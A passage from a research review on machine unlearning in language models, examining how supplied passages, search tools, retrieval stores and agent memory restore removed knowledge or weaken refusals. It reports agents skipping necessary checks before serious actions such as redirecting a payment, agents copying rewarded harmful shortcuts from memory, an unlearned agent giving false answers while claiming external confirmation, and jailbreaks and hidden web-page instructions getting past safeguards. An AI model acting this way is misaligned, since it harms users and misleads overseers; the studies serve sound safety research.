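With NPO and UNDIAL, a supplied passage restored most of the lost ability, as Shumailov and colleagues would predict, but with RMU it restored almost none. In one case, the RMU version of Gemma-2B-IT was asked for an author's full name, which the passage contained, but it mostly repeated the word "demon". Peng and colleagues think that a strong penalty on the forget set also affects how the model handles the same content when it appears in the context.

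Changing the weights doesn't change the context, but it can change how well the model uses it. After exact unlearning, a model should be able to use text on the topic as well as one that never saw the removed data, but an approximate method may leave the model unable to understand the topic at all.

Peng and colleagues treat this as a defect, because they are interested in harmless but protected material, such as a user's own records or a chapter of a copyrighted book. A user who uploads a file expects the assistant to be able to read it. Their fix adds a third term to the quantity that training minimizes:

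L = −λ_f · L_forget + λ_r · L_retain + λ_c · C

The λ values weight the terms. C measures how far the model's answers differ from the original model's when both have the passage. It is the average KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) over the forget set. Training therefore discourages the model from recalling a fact but encourages it to use the fact when someone supplies it. The scores without a passage rose by at most 0.06.

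For hazardous knowledge, a developer would want the model to be unable to use the removed information even when it appears in the context. The fix restores that ability almost completely, so applying it to a model unlearned for biosecurity would remove whatever protection the impaired reading had provided. Before choosing an unlearning method, a developer should therefore decide whether the model may use a supplied passage.

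Related text that doesn't contain the answer usually restores much less knowledge. Diamant and colleagues put question-and-answer pairs before WMDP biology questions, and most unlearned models stayed near 25% accuracy or dropped to it. The exception was a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with ELM, a method that trains a model to write about a topic as a novice would. School and college biology examples raised its score from 27% to 56%, compared with 66% before unlearning. The examples didn't give away the answers, so they seem to have prompted the model to use knowledge it still had.

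Knowledge can remain in a model even when text in the context fails to restore it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced a Yi-6B model's score from 78.9 to 0. Recovery through the context failed, but retraining raised the score to 78.2.

Circuit-breaking also quickly stopped working after fine-tuning, even on Wikipedia text. None of the models O'Brien and colleagues tested, including those with both filtering and circuit-breaking, withstood the combination of fine-tuning on the topic and a supplied passage. Circuit-breaking is therefore more useful when the developer keeps the weights private, since outsiders can then supply text but cannot retrain the model freely.

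### Why filtering works less well for conduct

O'Brien and colleagues also examined two smaller models from other researchers, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a few examples of compliance in the prompt. Circuit-breaking did help.

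Their explanation is that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents. Complying with a harmful request or insulting someone takes no special information. A model may even need to see bad behavior in training to learn to avoid it. These models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones. If it does hold, the shop could filter every unrequested refund out of its training data and still have an agent that copies the refunds recorded in its memory.

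### If a person could read the passage anyway

One might object that this doesn't matter much, because if a model can find a dangerous passage with a search tool, a person can use the same tool and read the passage without the model. O'Brien and colleagues accept this in a footnote, saying that the model is then likely to offer limited extra help. The objection fits their test well, because someone who can easily answer a question from the abstract gains little by asking a model.

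This argument is less convincing when the model does more than find a sentence. A good model can explain a paper, combine it with others and apply it to the user's problem, which a nonexpert with a search engine may not manage. The open-book test did not measure this kind of help, so its results cannot show how much of that help remains after filtering.

The objection also assumes that the person can get the passage themselves, but many stores are private. An employee may not have permission to open a colleague's medical file, while the company's assistant may be able to search it. If the assistant answers from the file, the harm comes from the model and its access together, because the employee could not have found the information by searching on their own.

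An agent sometimes acts on retrieved text that no person has read. For example, an agent that tests software overnight might find a published description of a security flaw and use it against a system it was supposed to leave alone. Developers who remove a capability from an agent often want to prevent the action, and for that purpose it makes no difference that the information was public.

Removed knowledge can also return without anyone trying to undo the removal. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used unlearning to make a model play a student who lacked certain knowledge. A second model then coached it over several rounds of dialogue, and part of the suppressed knowledge came back. The coaching was deliberate, but it was ordinary teaching, not an attack. A routine search or a helpful colleague could have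 a similar effect on a model whose developer wanted the knowledge to stay removed.

The objection is therefore strongest for public information that a person could use without help. In the other cases, the developer has to control what reaches the context or what the model does with it.

Shumailov and colleagues recommend filtering both the queries a model receives and the responses it gives. They expect filtering to be imperfect, partly because whether a query is harmful can depend on its context. They also consider teaching the model that some topics are off limits. That requires developers to foresee the harmful uses, and a user may get around it by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. A malicious user can also learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

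O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model's ability to use information in its context can also be an advantage. Much hazardous knowledge has legitimate uses, such as vaccine research. A provider could train a filtered model, keep the sensitive documents in a separate store, and connect that store only for users it trusts, such as vetted virologists. Other users would get a model that knows little about the subject. This works only while the provider runs the model, since anyone who downloads the weights can attach their own store. It also doesn't stop an untrusted user from pasting in a paper found elsewhere, so the provider would still need to check what users put in the context.

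## Recovery through document retrieval and search tools

Two experiments from 2026 tested unlearned models that had to search for information, unlike the models in the open-book test, and the results seem to conflict. In one, tools restored much of the knowledge that unlearning had removed, but in the other, tools lowered scores on both removed and retained knowledge.

### From a missing answer to a final reply

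Chen and colleagues asked a version of Qwen3-4B that had undergone unlearning who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, a collection that influenced Stephen King. The model answered "R. L. Stewart" on its own but correctly named H. P. Lovecraft when it had search tools.

The agent software gives the model the question and a list of tools. The model can answer or write a request that names a tool and a search query. If it writes a request, the software runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. To recover unlearned information this way, the model only has to write a sensible query and copy out the relevant part of the result. Developers try to preserve both skills when they make a model unlearn something else.

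Chen and colleagues assume that one company applies unlearning to a model and releases it, and that another company attaches the tools and writes the prompts. The first company then can't filter the search results. For example, it might remove the text of copyrighted books from the model, and a customer might then build a writing assistant that looks the books up online. Chen and colleagues are concerned with cases where the developer must stop the model from disclosing something, wherever the model gets it, and they don't regard every sourced lookup as a failure of unlearning.

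The tool doesn't always supply the answer. In another example, the unlearned agent had to say where King was born, but the question gave only a surname. The search found nothing specific. The agent reported this, then added that "based on general knowledge" King was born in Portland, Maine, which is correct. Without tools, the model had answered with Robert Louis Stevenson and Edinburgh. The birthplace must still have been in the weights, and something about working as an agent seems to have cued it. The experiment also counts this as recovery because only the final answer is scored.

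### How much comes back

Chen and colleagues tested unlearned models on the Harry Potter half of MUSE and on the first 100 public figures in RWKU. The agents could search the web and Wikipedia, open pages, and query local databases of book passages and biographies. Replies were scored by ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest series of words that the reply and the reference answer share in the same order, as a percentage of the reference answer's length. A reply that contains the whole reference answer scores 100, however long the reply is. The table gives the results for NPO. MUSE has its own test of book knowledge, but on both measures a lower score means more forgetting.

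| Test and model | Original | After NPO | After NPO, with tools | Original, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE Books, Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 43.3 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| RWKU, Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| RWKU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 67.6 |
| RWKU, Qwen3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

In four of the five cases, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them. The extra correct answers may not all be recovered knowledge, because tools also helped the original model with things it had never known. For example, the original Qwen3-4B attributed *The Lurking Fear* to Robert Bloch until it could search. Comparing the two models with tools is fairer. Unlearning lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 29.9 points without tools, but by only 0.7 points with them. In the other cases, tools eliminated between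 half and three-quarters of the drop.

Putting a model into an agent also changes its instructions and the format of its replies, which could affect the score even without tools. Chen and colleagues therefore ran Qwen3-4B in the same agent software with the tools turned off. The unlearned model scored 45.8, hardly more than the 44.6 it scored outside the agent, so nearly all of the rise to 68.6 came from the tools. When they replaced several of the search tools with similar ones, the score was still 64.0.

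The three other unlearning methods tested on RWKU had the same weakness. One, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, had the lowest score of the four without tools (42.9), but its score rose to 67.5 with tools. A model trained this way may still look up the answer if search is available.

### Training an agent not to look

Chen and colleagues' remedy, agentic tool unlearning, adds a second stage of training after ordinary unlearning. The model practices as an agent with working search tools, and another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the whole run and scores it. For questions about the forget set, the scores are:

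| Reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| +1.0 | Refused, or replied without giving anything away |
| +0.3 | Gave an ambiguous reply that did not clearly reveal the answer |
| −0.5 | Went looking for the target, but no answer appeared |
| −1.0 | Brought up information about the target somewhere in the run |
| −2.0 | Revealed or paraphrased the answer in its final reply |

A second set of rewards covers everything the model should keep. The model receives +1.0 for a correct, helpful answer and -1.0 for a needless refusal, so refusing every question would be a poor strategy. The training also includes 80 unrelated tool tasks, such as checking a calendar for conflicts, because otherwise the model might learn to avoid tools.

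The agent tries each question four times, and training compares the attempts with one another:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

R_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the agent did in that attempt. Suppose the rewards are +1, −0.5, −1 and −2. The mean is −0.625 and the sample standard deviation is 1.25, so the values of A are 1.3, 0.1, −0.3 and −1.1. Training strongly encourages the refusal, discourages the leak, and slightly encourages the fruitless search, because its reward was negative but above average. If the agent leaks the answer all four times, every A is zero and the agent learns nothing from the comparison. The researchers therefore tried to include safe replies, such as "I do not know", in every group.

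After this training, the Qwen3-4B agent's RWKU score fell from 68.6 to 47.5. It scored 45.1 with the tools turned off, so tools now added only 2.4 points. On MUSE Books, its score fell from 29.8 to 15.8.

However, the RWKU results vary widely by question type. The benchmark has fill-in-the-blank questions, direct questions, and adversarial questions worded to draw out the answer. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the trained agent scored 12.5, below the unlearned model's 26.5 without tools. On direct questions, it still scored 58.3, compared with 27.5 for the unlearned model without tools and 55.2 for the original model. Someone who asks the agent a direct question therefore gets about as much information as the original model would have given them.

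Chen and colleagues' threat model also lets the other company write the prompts. In their tests, the trained agent's score rose from 47.5 to 59.6 with an instruction to retrieve before answering, and to 57.7 with an instruction to copy the tool's output exactly. The agent without the second stage did much worse, scoring 89.9 under the first instruction, so the training still helps. But it can't be relied on against a company that wants the answer and can add a sentence to the prompt.

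The training can also damage knowledge that the model should keep. The Qwen3-4B agent's score on neighboring knowledge (facts closely related to the forgotten ones) fell from 60.6 to 55.8, although the Qwen3-8B agent's score rose from 80.7 to 85.7. Training the Qwen3-4B agent on fixed refusals instead left neighboring knowledge at 58.8 but reduced the forget-set score only to 59.9.

A false answer also counts as a success on the forget-set score. After the second stage, the agent still searched for *The Lurking Fear* but credited it to Ramsey Campbell, adding that "external knowledge confirms" this. Asked to complete "King of \_\_\_" for Stephen King, it wrote "abilia". Both replies withhold the correct answer, but a user would be better off with an honest refusal.

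Most of these results don't show how the agent would handle questions it hadn't practiced. Chen and colleagues checked this only for Stephen King, training on 28 questions and testing on 19 others. The score fell from 52.6 to 36.8. This is encouraging, but it rests on very few questions.

### When tools lower the score

Lin and colleagues built AUBench by adding a memory and a search tool to TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. They used gradient difference, NPO and KL minimization to remove knowledge of ten authors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. KL minimization raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's predictions on retained text close to the original's. They then asked the models 200 questions about the forgotten authors and 3,800 about the rest, under four conditions. In the memory condition, a program called Mem0 found relevant records and added them to the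 prompt. In the search condition, the model could query a fixed set of local author profiles, so changes to the live web could not affect the results.

The table gives the forget-set score first and the retain-set score second. Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8 and 50.2, and Qwen scored 43.6 and 43.4.

| Model and method | Alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
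| Llama, KL minimization | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen, KL minimization | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Search alone lowered every score in the table, even on questions about authors the models still knew, so the tool was probably not working properly. This weakens the apparent conflict with what Chen and colleagues found. Empty replies contributed to Qwen's lower scores but not to Llama's. After gradient difference and KL minimization, Llama called the search tool on 96% of forget-set questions and always replied, yet its answers got much worse.

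Lin and colleagues suggest that the search results may have conflicted with what unlearning had done to the model's knowledge. That would not easily explain why Llama after KL minimization, which unlearning had left almost unchanged, still lost half its retain-set score. A simpler explanation is that the search or the instructions for using it worked badly. In one published example, the model with search was asked about an author named Raven Marais and described a different author's childhood. Testing the original models with the same tool would have helped to separate these explanations, but Lin and colleagues tested them only without it. They acknowledge that the low retain-set scores limit what the experiment can establish about recovery through tools. The experiment is therefore not good evidence against Chen and colleagues' result.

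Once Qwen had both memory and search, KL minimization went from the lowest forget-set score of the three methods to the highest. Recovery through the search tool can't explain this reversal, because that agent used the tool on only 0.5% of the forget-set questions. Most of the rise came with memory alone, and the rest came when the search tool was also available.

The low score of 16.8 also partly reflected damage to the model. KL minimization had cut Qwen's retain-set score from 43.4 to 19.1, so the model had become worse at answering questions about any of the authors. With memory and the tool, its retain-set score rose to 63.0. The same repair that improved its answers about the other authors may also have made its answers about the forgotten ones more fluent.

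### What was in the memory?

The paper by Lin and colleagues is inconsistent about whether the memory contained the removed facts. According to a figure caption, the shared memory and the search profiles contain no record of the forgotten subject. But in the section on building the benchmark, Lin and colleagues write that they started from all 200 authors, and they list 4,000 fact records in the search files, one for every question in TOFU. They also write that the search files and the memory came from the same profiles. They conclude that memory can restore removed answers. This would be unsurprising if the memory contained the records, but if it didn't, it would have had to cue the model to produce the answers.

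The caption and the description could both be right if the full benchmark covers every author but the version used in the experiment left out the ten forgotten ones. The scores fit this explanation better. Averaged over the six unlearned models, memory raised the retain-set score from 34.9 to 56.8 but the forget-set score only from 29.7 to 33.7. If the records for both groups had been equally good, the gains should have been more similar, unless unlearning had left the models unable to use records about the forgotten authors. RMU had that effect in Peng and colleagues' tests, but NPO mostly did not, and the NPO models in this experiment also gained far less on the forget set than on the retain set.

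The Raven Marais example gives some support to the other side. In the reference answer, the author's father was a lawyer and the mother a zoologist, and this upbringing shaped the author's style. Without memory, Qwen's answer after NPO included neither profession, but with memory it correctly identified the mother as a zoologist. Either the memory had a record of this after all, or other records cued the model to recall it. Cueing is plausible because this model had kept its highest score on questions about parents. Still, this is one answer out of 200, and the caption seems more likely to be right.

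### What the overlap scores can support

The scores can't settle the matter either. AUBench compares words with a measure called token-level F1:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the reply + words in the reference)

Records about other authors could raise a score through wording alone. If the reference is "Her father was a lawyer and her mother was a zoologist," the reply "Her father was a baker and her mother was a florist" scores 82% because nine of its eleven words match, even though both facts are wrong. The reply "A lawyer and a zoologist" gets both facts right but scores 63%.

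A model never trained on the ten authors would show what score is possible without knowing anything about them. Lin and colleagues describe such a reference agent but report no scores for it. ROUGE-L scores from other work on TOFU give a rough idea. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, report 95.6 for a model trained on all the authors and 38.9 for one retrained without ten of them. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports almost the same figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 93.2 and 39.3. A model seems able to score nearly 40 by writing plausible answers about authors it doesn't know.

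ROUGE-L differs from F1, so 39 isn't an exact floor for AUBench, but it makes scores of 30.1 and 36.9 weak evidence that Qwen recovered any facts. The published replies about Raven Marais suggest the same. An answer that left out both parents' professions scored 22.5%, one that moved the author's early life to Bangkok scored 22.9%, and the one about the wrong author still scored 16.9%, which is close to Qwen's average after KL minimization, when it appeared to have forgotten the most.

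AUBench shows that memory greatly improved answers about the retained authors, but it does not show that memory restored what unlearning had removed. A better test would attach the same memory to a model that never learned about the ten authors and grade each reply on its facts instead of its wording.

### Editing the store so that the model withholds an answer

A retrieval store can also make a model appear to forget. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers with the help of passages fetched from such a store. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, use this to imitate forgetting without changing the model. This method is useful for models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, whose weights outsiders can't change.

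For each topic the model is supposed to forget, the researchers add two-part entries to the store. The model writes the first part, which describes five aspects of the topic by default, so that the search finds the entry when someone asks about it. The second part tells the model to keep the topic confidential and gives this instruction the highest priority. Another model drafts the instruction, and the researchers test it and redraft it if the first model still answers. A question about Harry Potter then retrieves a description of the books and an instruction not to discuss them. Other questions retrieve no such entry, so the model answers normally.

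Wang and colleagues tested unlearning by editing the retrieval store on 100 Wikipedia topics, with five questions each. GPT-4o compared answers from before and after the edit to judge whether the model had forgotten the topic. The method succeeded on every question with GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-2-7B, while gradient ascent succeeded on 32% with Llama-2-7B. Editing the store took about a minute for five topics, compared with 79 minutes for gradient ascent, and had almost no effect on general test scores.

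Editing the retrieval store also reduced unsafe answers. After fine-tuning on 25 harmful topics, such as robbery and cybercrime, Llama-2-7B gave harmful output on 91.2% of test questions. With the edited store, this fell to 0.8%, or one question in 125, while gradient ascent only reduced it to 43.2%.

These results are impressive, but they measure whether a model declines to answer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model still has the knowledge. If someone uses the same model through another application or turns retrieval off, the model never receives the instruction and answers as it did before. The fine-tuned Llama model would then produce harmful output on about nine questions in ten. Someone who downloads an open model also has no reason to install the retrieval store that restricts it.

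Even with the store attached, the protection works only if the search finds the right entry and the model follows the instruction in it. In the main tests, GPT-4o did the searching and always found the entry. Two conventional retrievers found it for about 98% of questions and missed it when a question didn't name the topic. Jailbreaks got past the instruction in up to 13% of attempts, partly because very long prompts made the entry harder to find. An operator could also remove the protection by accident, such as by rebuilding the store from its original documents.

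Methods that leave the original model unchanged and intervene only when a question looks forbidden are generally weakened by missed questions. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, O³, in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*. O³ uses a detector to decide how strongly to apply a separate unlearning module. After five removal requests on TOFU, a 3-billion-parameter model with O³ was almost as useful as the original, but its score for exact memorization of the removed answers was 0.91, compared with 0.99 before unlearning. Belieni and colleagues think the detector failed to flag many of the questions, so the unmodified model answered them.

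Editing the store to hide personal data can put that data at greater risk. To hide one training example, Wang and colleagues put the example itself in the store, followed by an instruction to keep it secret. In their illustration, the example is a person's home address and email, which are then in both the weights and the store, and the system adds them to the context whenever someone asks about that person. Huang and colleagues object to a related method, which puts altered versions of the examples to be forgotten in the prompt, because the developer has to keep a growing list of sensitive information that an attacker might extract. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of that method, but their own entries for individual examples share the problem.

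A store makes removal easier when the facts were never in the weights. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model trained to look facts up in an external memory instead of memorizing them, so an operator can remove a fact by deleting its entry. To check that the facts are outside the weights, the researchers block the special markers that start a lookup, which forces the model to answer from its weights alone. Turning off retrieval cuts the model off from the facts, whereas with Wang and colleagues' method it would bring the hidden knowledge back.

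## How retrieved documents and remembered experience change conduct

Before safety training, a language model tends to attempt whatever someone asks. Afterward it refuses most harmful requests, although much of the knowledge needed to carry them out is still in its weights. Retrieved documents and memories can make the model less likely to refuse, even when they contain no dangerous information.

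Sometimes a behavior that training had suppressed, such as compliance with harmful requests, comes back, which is direct evidence about whether removal lasts. In other cases the system picks up a new habit, as the refund agent did. This is only indirect evidence, because it shows how strongly stored text can steer a model but not whether training could have prevented the habit.

The main experiments used models with ordinary safety training, not models that had undergone unlearning. The same stores might undo either kind of training, though perhaps to different degrees.

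### Refusals when documents are attached

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered once on its own and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each reply was unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of the questions on its own and to 9.2% with the paragraphs. The number of harm categories in which it was unsafe rose from 7 to all 16.

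Some of the retrieved paragraphs contained harmful information. For example, a question about writing malware can bring up an article that explains how a famous virus worked. However, two models checked the retrieved paragraphs and found a harmful answer in only 5.3% of the sets. With the other 94.7%, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe replies 7.9% of the time. Because safe sets were much more common, they accounted for 82% of its unsafe replies. The table shows the share of unsafe replies for seven of the models.

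| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, this is a suppressed behavior returning, since the model almost never gave such answers without documents. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without the safety training, supports this reading. It had little restraint to lose, and safe documents hardly changed its behavior. Gemma's good result is misleading because the model was probably just bad at using its documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions even though the documents contained the answer.

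An and colleagues found two patterns in a sample of unsafe replies to safe documents. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful material from its own knowledge. They suspect that the model's refusals don't carry over because summarizing sources is too unlike the tasks in safety training. Jailbreak prompts that they had optimized against Llama-3-8B without documents mostly failed once documents were attached, so testing a model without retrieval can either underestimate or overestimate the risk with it.

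### Testing the explanations

Documents make the context longer, bring up the forbidden topic and may supply the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated these effects by choosing the documents themselves. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

- no documents
- a Wikipedia article that contained at least part of the answer
- articles on the same topic that did not contain the answer
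- articles on unrelated subjects, such as birds and climate change

A reply counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. All five models gave harmful replies most often when the documents contained the answer. When the articles were only on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful replies at roughly the same rate as without documents, or at a lower rate. Phi's rate was slightly higher than without documents, and Qwen-2.5-7B's was clearly higher. Every model gave harmful replies least often with unrelated articles.

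A longer context is therefore not enough to weaken refusals. An and colleagues found that unsafe replies became more common as they added documents, but those documents were relevant, so the models also got more material on the topic. However, the low rates of unsafe replies with unrelated articles aren't evidence of better restraint. The models had instructions to answer only from the documents, and in many refusals they said only that the information wasn't there. A model that declines because an article on birds doesn't mention explosives might help if it had an article that did.

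The table shows how often replies contained the specific harmful information the question asked for. This measures accuracy, and the classifiers did not flag every accurate reply as harmful.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
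| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The large increases in the second column combine in-context restoration with a greater tendency to comply, because an article with the answer gives the model facts it may never have had. Qwen's harmful replies when given articles without the answer are better evidence that a suppressed behavior returned. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused if it had no documents. Given articles on the same topic, it wrote that they did not contain the information, then described the steps from its own knowledge. Given unrelated articles, it wrote only that the information was missing. However, Qwen was hardly more accurate with on-topic articles than with none, so some of its extra harmful replies probably lacked the details the user wanted.

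These results are less alarming than those of An and colleagues, particularly for Llama. One reason may be that An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if both checking models judged it unsafe, so some of their "safe" sets may have contained useful answers. Another may be that the questions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* were based on details in particular Wikipedia articles, which a small model may not know and so cannot reveal, while many of the older questions were more general.

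Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a stronger effect from the topic alone. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each page from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (directly enables it). Even pages that argued against the act or warned of its dangers increased harmful compliance by 25% on average compared with no page. The harmful content came from the models, not the pages.

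They also varied how the page reached the model. In the agent condition, one message asked the model to fetch the page and carry out the harmful request. In another, the user first asked it to fetch the page and made the harmful request only in the next message. For relevant pages, they describe the rise in harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, as

ΔH = α + β · B + γ · s

α is the rise in harmfulness caused by a relevant page that opposes the act. B is 1 if the model fetches the page and answers the request in the same turn, and 0 otherwise. The stance s runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for an enabling one, so γ is the additional rise from the most enabling page. Across the eight models, harmfulness averaged 2.66 when the model fetched and answered in the same turn and 2.44 when it did them separately, so β is about 0.22. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to finish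 a request once it has begun carrying it out.

Four of their eight models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, which also includes the model that on-topic articles affected most in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. That may partly explain why the topic seems to matter more in their results. The wording of the requests could also account for some of the pages' effect. Prompts without a page contained only the harmful request, while those with a page also included a phrase such as "based on the content", which may suggest that an answer is expected. Relevant pages had more effect than irrelevant ones, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

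Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes this happening when harmful passages appear among the retrieved documents. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that refuses more often still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

Together, these experiments best support the explanation that the effect depends on both the documents' topic and the model. In some models, even harmless documents on a forbidden topic can bring back suppressed answers. Removing harmful answers from the store should prevent the largest increases in unsafe answers, but for a model like Qwen it won't prevent all of them.

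### Memories of ordinary work

An agent's own records can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues also studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then sent it harmful coding requests, with and without those strategies in its context.

The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The attack success rate, which measures how often the agent produced the harmful output requested, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, about a quarter of the replies were neither refusals nor successes, so the drop in refusals overstates how much usable harmful code the agent wrote. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of a suppressed behavior returning. The weights did not change, and the agent had learned its strategies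 from fixing ordinary bugs.

Shao and colleagues think the agent relied too much on past experience without questioning whether it applied. Alternatively, any long block of technical advice might have made the model treat a harmful request as routine work. Repeating the test with unrelated technical notes of the same length would help distinguish between these explanations.

Memories of carrying out harmful tasks reduce safety more predictably. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a GPT-4o agent that stored its experience from both harmless and harmful tasks. The agent became steadily less safe when its memory included records of it carrying out harmful tasks. Records of refusals made it safer but less useful.

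### Shortcuts that earned good ratings

The refund habit is a different kind of failure because the agent learns it from its own successes. Shao and colleagues studied such shortcuts more widely with 40 hand-built cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained past actions and their feedback, followed by a new query. The past actions had worked well, but repeating them would harm the user or the business. In one medical case, a patient had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply.

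None of the seven leading models tested gave an unsafe reply without the memories, but with them, the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. As far as the tests could show, these behaviors were new. The researchers wrote the memories to make the shortcut tempting, so the 71.8% measures how readily the models follow such memories, not how often an agent in normal use would collect them.

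The refund simulation addresses that second matter, but only for one agent. Each check used only ten test queries, so a single query changes the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, and the exact timing of the collapse at round 60 is uncertain. The researchers used the agent's logs to trace the collapse to one highly rated refund. Rerunning the simulation with that record deleted would better test whether it caused the collapse.

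As a remedy, Shao and colleagues told the agents that memories were "for reference only" and that they must decide independently. In the 40 cases, this reduced the unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, regaining only about a quarter of the refusals it had lost. Attack success against it fell from 20.6% to 13.1%.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 40-case experiment on eleven newer models. This shows whether newer models have the same weakness, but it isn't an independent replication because several researchers worked on both papers. The table gives the average share of unsafe replies across the eleven models.

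| Area | No memory | With memory | With memory and the mitigation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

In service and medicine, the models again learned almost all of the bad conduct from memory. But in sales, ten of the eleven models already behaved badly in 40% to 80% of cases without any memory, so the stored successes mostly strengthened an existing tendency.

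Results also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe replies in any area, with or without memory. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0% to 100% in service with memory but stayed at 0% in finance. The mitigation prompt eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe replies in sales but did not reduce those in service, and two other models gave more unsafe replies in sales. Liu and colleagues attribute those increases to the prompt backfiring, but they could also be chance. Each was 20 percentage points, which is only two cases if the 40 cases were divided evenly among the four areas.

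Claude Sonnet 4.5's result shows that a model can read about a rewarded shortcut and not take it. For most of the other models, a sentence of caution did not counteract a history of good ratings.

An agent's memory can also make it safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their own core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models, with the largest drop from 53% to 33%. Many of the network's popular posts discussed security, which probably made the agents more suspicious. Posts praising speed and obedience might have had the opposite effect.

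### Permission that spreads to other tasks

A memory can cause trouble even if nobody rewarded a bad action. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent received the note and a much more serious task, such as redirecting a large payment, where checking first would have revealed a problem.

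Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of these tests. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. The agents had learned a new behavior from their own notes, or at least had stopped taking a precaution they almost always took without notes.

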